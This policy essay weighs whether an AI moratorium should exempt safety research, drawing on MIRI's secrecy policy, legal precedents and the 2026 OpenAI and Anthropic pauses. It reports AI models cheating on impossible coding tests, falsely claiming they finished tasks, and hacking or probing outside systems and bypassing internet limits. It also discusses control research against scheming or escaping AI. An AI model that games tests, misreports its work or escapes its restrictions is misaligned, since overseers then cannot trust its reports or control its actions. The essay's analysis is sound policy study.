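In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its research internal unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares wanted researchers to spend their time on new work and thought few outsiders would benefit from half-formed ideas. He also thought it was very hard to predict how a successful theory of alignment would affect capabilities.

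He illustrates this with two examples. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster. If alignment theory is like interval arithmetic, everyone should publish it. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to developing machine learning methods that can. If alignment theory is like probability theory, publishing it might do harm, and the harm might not appear for five or ten years.

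Soares also gave a psychological reason for the policy. MIRI's researchers had found themselves avoiding ideas they knew might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at private retreats where nobody would share anything. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty attracting staff and donors, but thought the policy would speed up research overall.

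The results do not show whether he was right. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three more research staff than at the time of its 2017 fundraiser and said that recruitment was going well, but much of that period came before MIRI announced the policy. At the end of 2020, MIRI said its new research directions had largely failed. Secrecy may have contributed by depriving the researchers of criticism, or the ideas may have been wrong, but outsiders cannot judge because MIRI kept most of the work private.

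MIRI's experience is a useful example of restricted circulation, under which people can do the research but cannot share it freely. It is a poor argument for a ban, because MIRI's researchers kept working and the main benefit Soares claimed for secrecy was that they would work faster.

### How the law has restricted ideas

Scher and colleagues cite American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent for the restrictions they propose. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret unless the government declassifies it, no matter who produces it. A physicist with no government job could therefore create secret information, which is why people call it "born secret".

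In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government's use of the born-secret rule was constitutional.

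The rule would be much harder to apply to AI theory. An official can usually recognise a bomb design, but a theorem about wide networks could help measure the risk of a catastrophe, reduce the cost of training, or do neither. Morland's readers also still lacked plutonium and enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Under a moratorium, limited access to chips could similarly hold back a secret project, but less reliably, because a better training method reduces the number of chips it needs.

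The United States tried to control cryptography through export law, which for decades treated strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, finding that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the rehearing took place.

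A less well-known arrangement from the same field may be more useful to a drafter. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but could not require them, and some researchers took part. Researchers could accept this much more easily than a ban, although it could not stop an author who was determined to publish.

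### Publication, restricted circulation or a ban

A ban is the hardest option to justify for theory. It would stop the people most likely to help meet the exit condition, and inspectors would have no reliable way to find those who carried on secretly. Even an imperfect ban would probably slow progress, as its supporters can argue, because most researchers obey the law and ideas develop faster when many people discuss them. But it would slow the ideas that would help end the moratorium just as much.

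Open publication is best for theorists. For example, ARC is running a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, and outsiders could not enter if the algorithms were secret. Openness also matters if ending the moratorium requires a scientific consensus, because scientists cannot reach one about research they are not allowed to read.

Publishing a result would be reckless if it showed directly how to train a model with much less computation. A reasonable rule would let theorists do and publish their research by default, and require review before publication only when a result has a demonstrated use in making training cheaper or models more capable. Reviewers could then restrict the result to approved researchers, including some outside the author's institution, so that the author still received criticism. Reviewers should have a deadline, because otherwise they could turn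 the review into a ban by never answering.

Such a rule would probably cover muP once its inventors had shown that it worked on language models. It would not cover the earlier mathematics behind muP, or any theory whose uses appear only after ten years. To cover those too, reviewers would have to restrict nearly everything theorists learn about neural networks.

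## How an exemption could undo a moratorium

A broad exemption would let developers keep training models and trying new methods whenever the work had a safety purpose. Opponents fear that so much capability research would continue under the label of safety that the moratorium would achieve very little. They may be right, but some capability research would also continue under a moratorium without an exemption, and that moratorium might have to last much longer.

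### Relabelling capability research

The companies that a moratorium would stop have the most capable models, many of the people who know how to train them, and the most money to lose. They would also write the applications for their own exemptions. Suppose a company's coding agent often gives up halfway through a long task and reports that it has finished. Before the moratorium, a product team would work on this because customers complained. During the moratorium, the same team could call that work honesty research. That would be partly true, but the improved agent would probably also finish more tasks and sell better.

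Officials would find it hard to tell which benefit was larger. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again, while alignment researchers cannot directly measure what they care about and have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. A company might therefore learn within days that a project had improved its product, while officials might never learn whether it had made superintelligence safer. Ren and colleagues complained that researchers already emphasise safety to attract grants. An exemption would strengthen that incentive, because permission to keep training would be worth far more than a grant.

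Honest safety research could also undermine a moratorium. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He worries less about AI escaping human control than about the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. A method that makes a model do exactly what its user wants increases the danger if that user wants to build a weapon.

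In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith responds to worries of this kind by arguing that safety researchers add little to capability research compared with companies' enormous spending on it. Christiano made much the same argument about RLHF. This defence is much weaker once a moratorium has stopped most of that spending.

A better reply is that excluding the companies' safety teams would lose valuable expertise, since they know the most capable models best and may have worked with them for months before anyone outside. The drafter could still exempt their work without letting the companies decide what counts as safety research. A company with a culture of building bigger models, and contracts that would make it rich if it resumed, is poorly placed to make that decision. Some of the researchers could move to independent institutions, as long as those institutions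 had access to the models.

Openness would also make relabelling harder. Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have proposed Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would require frontier training data centres to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. A company could hardly pass off a cheaper training method as honesty research if its competitors' engineers could read the details, but those engineers could also copy the method. Copying would be a bigger problem for a moratorium, which is supposed to stop progress, than for Plan A, which would let AI progress at a pace closer to historical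 norms and reach superintelligence around 2040.

Developers could still relabel prohibited research if a moratorium did not exempt safety work. The MIRI draft permits work on specific applications such as self-driving cars, so a company could describe general research as work on an application. Any permitted category gives developers a reason to stretch it, but safety is unusually easy to stretch because almost any improvement in how reliably a model behaves could count.

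### Whether control research makes untrustworthy systems acceptable

Control research aims to let people use AI systems they cannot trust. If it succeeds, a company could tell officials that nobody needs to know its model's goals, because the model could not do serious harm. That may be a good reason to keep using a frozen model, but the company could then use the same argument to ask for permission to train the next one. Some people who favour a slow, supervised build-up would let developers keep training models, up to the most powerful AI they could confidently control. Supporters of a full halt think a system that could do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous.

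The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a different objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), that control addresses a fairly small part of the risk. In the scenario he imagines, developers first build AI of roughly human ability and then use it to help build superintelligence. Control research aims to prevent serious harm even if the earlier AI is scheming, or deliberately working against its developers. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from the superintelligence, and that the earlier AI is more likely to contribute to that danger through bad research than through sabotage.

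In the outcome Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its AI how to align superintelligence and gets an answer that looks right. Nobody can test the answer without building a superintelligence, so the company goes ahead, and the answer is wrong. Proof beforehand that the AI was not scheming would not have made its answer correct. Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks the other risks are much larger. He also says control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to work on superintelligence.

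Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, accepts these limitations but doesn't think they justify giving control less than about 20% of total safety effort. He thinks stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile, and that control techniques would probably reduce the risk from moderately superhuman systems too. He also considers getting useful research out of a scheming AI to be part of the field's job. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

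One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* used made-up numbers, with a 10% chance of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% chance from superintelligence. The commenter assumed that each billion dollars spent on either problem adds one to the log-odds of surviving it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and concluded that both deserve billions. But the same assumptions support Wentworth's ranking. The initial chance of surviving both dangers is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The first billion dollars would raise this to about 0.96% if spent on control and about 2.4% if spent on alignment.

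Even if Wentworth is right about priorities, that is not enough reason for a moratorium to ban control research. A government that agreed with him could fund alignment more and let control researchers continue their work. To justify a ban, someone would have to show that control research does harm.

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit says he thinks control measures will mostly prevent the small and medium-sized accidents that might otherwise frighten governments into acting, and do little to prevent the worst ones. He compares them to a dam that holds back ordinary floods. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so a flood too big for the dam does more damage than it would have done without one. He expects companies to use vague, reassuring terms when they describe incidents they have contained.

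A defender of control replied that looking for misbehaviour makes people more likely to find evidence of it. If an AI sabotaged a company's research, nobody outside would see an accident, so only the company could catch it. Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. A company's safety team might learn of a serious incident without the public hearing about it, and he doubts that the company would shut its model down. Kulveit calls his argument a guess, and it depends a good deal on companies keeping such incidents quiet. A law requiring companies to report them would address much of his objection without stopping the research.

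Other critics worry that if control makes untrustworthy AI useful for alignment research, companies will also use that AI for capability research, and safety will fall further behind. One of them would feel better about control if its advocates also sought some kind of pause on superintelligence. The advocates reply that they have never presented control as a complete plan, and that companies should be very wary of building systems far more intelligent than people. A moratorium would supply such a pause, so control research is easier to defend during a moratorium than without one, provided that officials don't treat the research's success as permission to train a more capable model.

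### Automating alignment research

A company that wants to build a more capable model could argue that it needs the model to do alignment research. But a model that did alignment research well could probably do capability research too, and the MIRI draft is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research.

Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI has disbanded its Superalignment team, whose goal was to automate alignment research, and that no company had published a detailed plan for doing so. They doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly. They add that the systems would have to be either aligned already or safe to use despite being misaligned. They consider both unlikely and think it would be hard to justify confidence in either, so they call the approach an irresponsible gamble.

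Carlsmith thinks carefully used AI labour offers the best chance of success. He compares two plans. In one, humans work out how to align superintelligence by themselves. In the other, they first build an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and continue with its help. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research, so the second plan can work if the first can, and might work even if the first can't.

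This argument shows that the second plan is possible whenever the first is, but not that the second is safer during a long moratorium. The first plan never requires anyone to build a dangerous research system before they know how to align it. Carlsmith's preference also depends on his doubt that governments can restrain AI development for long. If they could maintain a moratorium for 30 years, the slowness of human researchers would matter less.

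The dispute also depends on whether people could check the AI's work. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental work, because scientists have a good record of evaluating it. He is less optimistic about checking work on conceptual questions that experiments or formal proofs can't settle. He would have AI systems do a lot of experimental work first, some of it on better ways to check conceptual research.

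Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic and argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if no AI is scheming. Suppose each generation of AI helps researchers estimate whether the next is safe. If researchers train an AI on human approval, any remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. The AI might also make mistakes that no human would make, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

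These worries already apply to current systems. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Developers can easily catch many such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to catch as the tasks get harder.

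They also warn that people could draw the wrong conclusion from individually sound studies. Suppose ten safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 30%. Copies of one AI system share their weights and training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of ten separate human teams.

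Scientists usually recover from such mistakes. Physicists once believed in the aether, an invisible medium for carrying light, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory. But if people wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* noted that capability researchers, by contrast, can measure success by revenue and try again after a failure. The commenter concluded that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

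Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to study how AI systems generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot, and how to improve human supervision of the harder tasks. Much of this research would need AI systems, so a moratorium that forbade all use of AI in alignment research could prevent people from finding out whether the plan works.

The drafter can treat using existing models separately from building new ones. Carlsmith says that people who want AI to help with safety can focus on using AI labour once it is available, although he also favours speeding up some applications especially useful for safety. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues suggests that existing models can already do some of this work. An exemption for using them would give the plan a fair trial. A company that wanted to build a better research system could then be asked for much stronger evidence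 than the plan's promise.

Carlsmith concedes that companies could use the idea as cover for dangerous development, but replies that this doesn't make the idea wrong. That is true, but whoever drafts an exemption also has to consider misuse, because companies will look for the most the wording allows.

### How much capability could leak

The following calculation is illustrative. Nobody has measured how much capability leaks from safety research, and the leakage rates and durations are invented.

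Suppose that algorithmic progress normally cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year. During a moratorium, progress continues at a fraction L of its normal speed for T years. The total gain is then

gain = r^(L × T).

With r = 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, eight years of normal progress (L = 1) would give a gain of 3⁸, or about 6,600. A moratorium with an exemption might allow progress at 15% of the normal speed but end after eight years because researchers met the exit condition sooner. A moratorium without one might last 30 years, with secret projects and work that remained legal continuing progress at 5% of the normal speed. A much looser exemption might allow progress at 40% of the normal speed for eight years.

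If the gain is 4, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the moratorium can produce a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ at the start. To keep the MIRI draft's ceiling equally strict, officials would have to divide it by the gain:

| Case | L | T (years) | L × T | Gain | Ceiling needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 0.15 | 8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| No exemption | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
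| Leaky exemption | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 | 34 | 3.0 × 10²² FLOP |

The first exemption leaks less in total than having no exemption, even though it leaks three times as fast. The leaky exemption is far worse, with a ceiling that would fall almost to 10²², the level above which the MIRI draft requires approval. Scher and colleagues also point out that inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. To stay equally strict, the draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have to fall to about four chips with the first exemption, three with none, and less than half a chip with the leaky one, at which point officials would have to worry about individual computers.

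For any r above 1, the moratorium with the smaller L × T leaks less in total, because L × T is the number of years of normal progress that get through. An exemption can therefore triple the rate of leakage and still reduce the total if it makes the moratorium less than a third as long. In this example, the exemption shortens the moratorium from 30 years to eight, so it reduces total leakage as long as L stays below 1.5/8, or about 0.19. If the exempted research took 12 years instead of eight, L × T would be 1.8, and the moratorium would leak more than it would without the exemption.

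### How fast algorithms improve

The size of the gain does depend on r, and estimates of r vary widely. The threefold figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. Carlsmith's 2026 essay cites an estimate of a halving every eight months, which is about 2.8 times a year.

Some estimates from 2025 are much further apart. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the earlier gains to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. They estimate that improvements that help about equally at any scale added up to less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year. This suggests that a ceiling on training runs might also slow algorithmic progress, because some new methods are only worthwhile at large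 scale.

Aaron Scher of MIRI reached a very different figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He estimated that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so his figure may overstate how quickly anyone could move beyond the frontier. But a moratorium also has to stop people from catching up in secret.

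These are the gains for the same three cases at different rates:

| Case | r = 1.5 | r = 3 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 1.6 | 3.7 | 28 |
| No exemption | 1.8 | 5.2 | 64 |
| Leaky exemption | 3.7 | 34 | about 7,100 |

The order is the same in every column, but the consequences grow with the rate. At 1.5 times a year, even the leaky exemption does no more damage than the careful one does at the MIRI rate. At 16 times a year, officials would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to offset the leaky exemption, and they probably couldn't enforce a ceiling that low. A drafter who believes the higher estimates should worry much more about small differences in leakage.

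### What the calculation leaves out

Progress sometimes comes in jumps. One advance as large as the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving would raise the first exemption's total gain from 3.7-fold to 27-fold. An exemption probably makes such an advance more likely in any given year, because more people are working on AI, but a 30-year moratorium gives a secret project more time to find one.

Leakage would also make the gain come sooner. After eight years, the gain would be 3.7 with the exemption and about 1.6 without it. Without the exemption, it would take 24 years to reach 3.7. If models became dangerous at a gain of 3, they would reach that point in under seven years with the exemption and in 20 without it. Officials could prevent this by lowering the ceiling in time, but they would have to know how much had leaked. Lowering the ceiling after somebody had trained a dangerous model and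 copied its weights would not remove the copies.

The most important assumption is that the exempted research succeeds. If it never meets the exit condition and the moratorium continues for 30 years with the exemption in place, L × T is 4.5 and the gain is about 140. Suppose instead that the research either succeeds after eight years or has still not succeeded after 30. The chance of success would have to be above 91% for a moratorium with the exemption to leak fewer years of progress on average than the 1.5 leaked without one. If the exemption expired after eight years and leakage then fell to 5%, the required chance would fall to about 73%. Both figures favor the moratorium without an exemption, because they assume it is certain to end after 30 years even though its researchers would have fewer ways to meet the exit condition.

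The calculation also counts only the progress that leaks and ignores what people learn during the moratorium. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can leave people worse off than before. It might use up the political support for a pause and erode their lead over other developers while the world's supply of chips keeps growing. AI could then advance even faster once the slowdown ended. The author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing. But a moratorium that researchers spent learning how to align advanced models would be better than one with the same L × T that they spent waiting for permission to start.

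## What the company pauses of 2026 stopped and what they let continue

A handful of voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are the closest thing to a real trial of an exemption. Most followed incidents in which AI agents broke into or probed computer systems without permission. The companies wrote their own rules and could change them at any time, but they still had to decide which safety work could continue.

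### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced this pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. During the pause, staff used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test safeguards and look for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI wanted that evidence before going ahead with the large run, so the pause had a condition for ending and allowed the research needed to meet it.

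The words "intended for deployment" seem to exempt purely experimental training, which would protect a good deal of alignment research. A law could not rely on that wording, because a company can train a model as an experiment and later decide to sell it. The hold on the largest run is easier to check because it depends on size.

Another restriction affected safety researchers more directly. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Alignment researchers whose experiments needed an agent to write and run code had to stop, as did capability researchers. OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed tasks individually before letting them resume. In mid-August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting for more secure systems.

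OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to those systems, but the researchers still had to meet the security requirements. That seems sensible when the danger comes from running the model, since an agent that escapes during an honesty experiment can do as much damage as one that escapes during a product test.

Work that resumed also came under closer monitoring. Classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. Safety evaluations that use tools also require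 this extra computation, but they benefit from earlier safety research because the classifiers apply work on detecting misbehaviour from a model's activations.

The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked when the two weeks had begun. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the largest run on August 28.

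### OpenAI's September pause

In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. The company said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "Other" most likely excludes only the run that had already stopped, and the pause does not appear to exempt safety work.

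The phrase "with tool-use" is harder to interpret. If it applies to training, evaluation and inference, researchers could still have tested a model's honesty by asking it questions, because that requires no tools. If it applies only to inference (running a finished model), all evaluation of the most capable models had to stop. On either reading, researchers could not give a model tools and test whether it would try to escape, although this was the behaviour OpenAI most needed to understand. Interpretability researchers were probably less affected, because they can ask a model a question and record its internal activity without tools.

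A company can clear up this kind of ambiguity by emailing its staff, but in a law with criminal penalties, a misplaced "with tool-use" could determine whether a safety evaluation is a crime.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those. Because the proposal covers "any" such run, an alignment team would also need the documentation to do reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

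OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. At least some of the paused work had presumably resumed by then, but the release date does not show when safety evaluations restarted or whether they restarted before capability research.

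### Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations

Anthropic's summer pause stopped some safety testing. From July the company halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can break into computer systems. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It described both measures on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

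Most drafters would probably exempt dangerous-capability evaluations. In this case, an unconditional exemption would have let Anthropic keep running the evaluations in which its models had broken into real organisations. A long halt would also have its own risks, because a company that stops testing learns less about what its next model can do.

Some of the work needed to make the tests safe could continue without new tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Researchers can study such records without letting a model attack anything. A moratorium could therefore exempt the study of past evaluations outright, and exempt new cyber evaluations only if the evaluators first show that the model cannot reach outside systems.

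### The delay to Anthropic's next model

In his September essay, Amodei called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His description supports the view that researchers still have plenty to learn from frozen models, although he wants to keep training new ones. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists interpretability among the four things he wanted companies to spend the time on, along with alignment, testing and better day-to-day operations.

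On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed steps that Anthropic had since taken voluntarily. He also proposed legislation based on risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and limits on the pace of frontier development.

Anthropic's largest pause is a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, which moved the start from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. The company will wait longer if progress on safety and security is not good enough by January. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

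Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Such moves are an advantage of exempting safety work from a moratorium, because people who would have been preparing the next model can work on safety instead.

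But some of the safety work is very close to what the reassigned staff did before. Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to make models better aligned. These changes could easily make models more capable as well, and the same staff may return to capability research when the delay ends. The history of RLHF is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

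Anthropic also assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting models, before using them in training. Such a check might have caught a design like Astra's before a full training run. It also suggests that algorithmic research has not stopped. If that research continued at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use, six weeks would bring a gain of

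3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14,

so the January run could reach the same capability with about 12% less computation. Progress was probably slower with so many people working on other things, but a delay to one training run is not a six-week halt in AI progress.

Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Outside safety researchers will have to wait for those models.

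### The 14-day rule

The part of the essay most relevant to an exemption is Anthropic's experiment in restricting how it uses its own models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work during that time, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei would like the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.

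The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his examples, which range from models writing code that filters training data, as they have for years, to a possible future model that builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a line somewhere in between, and thinks even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

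Most of the tests discussed earlier would permit or forbid a whole project depending on whether it is safety research. Anthropic's rule restricts only the use of its newest model. Suppose two researchers want that model to write training code, one to reduce deception and the other to improve mathematics. The first can use it as soon as Anthropic has cleared it, and the second can start the same day with last year's model. If the company wrongly classifies an honesty project as capability research, the researcher loses two weeks' use of the newest model, a far smaller loss than a ban on the project.

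The gain from cheating is small for the same reason. If capability research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of D days delays it by

D × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model made research 20% faster (an invented figure), the 14-day rule would set the company's research back by about 2.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by 10 to 15. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day rule would cause a delay of only a week. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, largely because of AI assistance. But that speedup came over about a year and several models, so the gain from one new model is probably smaller.

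The same figures show how little the rule slows AI. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, and calculates that six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. His calculation assumes that nothing else advances during the waits, which is generous to Amodei because older models can go on doing capability research. With a 20% improvement per generation, the delay would be only two weeks. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Reece, who is more favourable, admits that 14 days isn't long but thinks the rule would prevent a runaway loop in which models improve one another without review.

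How much safety researchers benefit depends on how quickly Anthropic clears a model for internal use. If clearance takes ten days, they get a four-day head start over capability researchers, and if it takes two weeks, they get none. With a 90-day wait and the same ten-day clearance, they would get 80 days, enough time to find at least some of the new model's problems before capability researchers used it to help design the next one. The longer wait would also slow capability research.

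A moratorium lasting years would give companies a much stronger reason to relabel capability research as exempt work than a two-week wait does. Anthropic's experience may show whether staff can sort uses of a model in practice, but it will not show how accurately they would do so under that stronger incentive.

### Who draws the line, and who can check

Anthropic has some discretion in deciding which models advance the frontier, when their training is finished, and which projects count as safety research. For example, the quoted wording covers the period "after training", so it may not stop staff from using an unfinished version of a model for capability research.

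Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against relying on the company. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin, so outsiders cannot confirm that the delay happened. It compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions its writer gives his coding agents, and one of those agents twice ignored a rule in capital letters. He would trust a restriction built into software more than a promise.

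There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October for its public share offering, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The writer accepts that something was probably delayed. But the prospectus doesn't show what staff used a model for on the ninth day after training. An outsider would need records of the model's tasks to check that, and enough expertise to recognise capability research under another name.

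The embedded evaluators might eventually do this, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. Both problems would affect an exemption that depended on companies' own records.

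Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people read the September essay as marketing before the company's stock-market debut, although he takes Amodei's worries at face value. The writer at Tech Trenches is less charitable. Anthropic began trading on November 19, and the second essay appeared eleven days later. He notes that the company released new models in September and November, so customers still got new products while it delayed a training run that nobody could see. Shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but he concedes that the essay may not be the cause, because index funds had to buy shares that day.

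Amodei, on the other hand, calls the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can lose money by waiting and still gain a reputation for caution. It would lose less if the law made its competitors wait too.

### OpenAI's proposal for thresholds

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different approach. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 22 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, the day of Amodei's essay. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits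 could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. They also argue for common standards on the grounds that OpenAI's September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

As Reece notes, Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are mainly concerned with how much more intelligent than people it becomes. For research, the main difference is that a threshold would not require anyone to sort projects by purpose. Both kinds of research could continue below the threshold, but above it neither alignment teams nor product teams could train a new model until monitoring had improved enough.

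Companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for monitoring research, since they could not build the next model without it. But they would also have a reason to prefer monitoring tests that are easy to pass. Every success in monitoring would also bring the next increase in capability closer, which supporters of a long moratorium would oppose.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

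exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Companies can measure this easily, and OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models, the versions before post-training. But a base model's perplexity does not change when a developer adds reinforcement learning, better tools or more time to reason. A company could comply with a perplexity limit while its products became much more capable, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations too.

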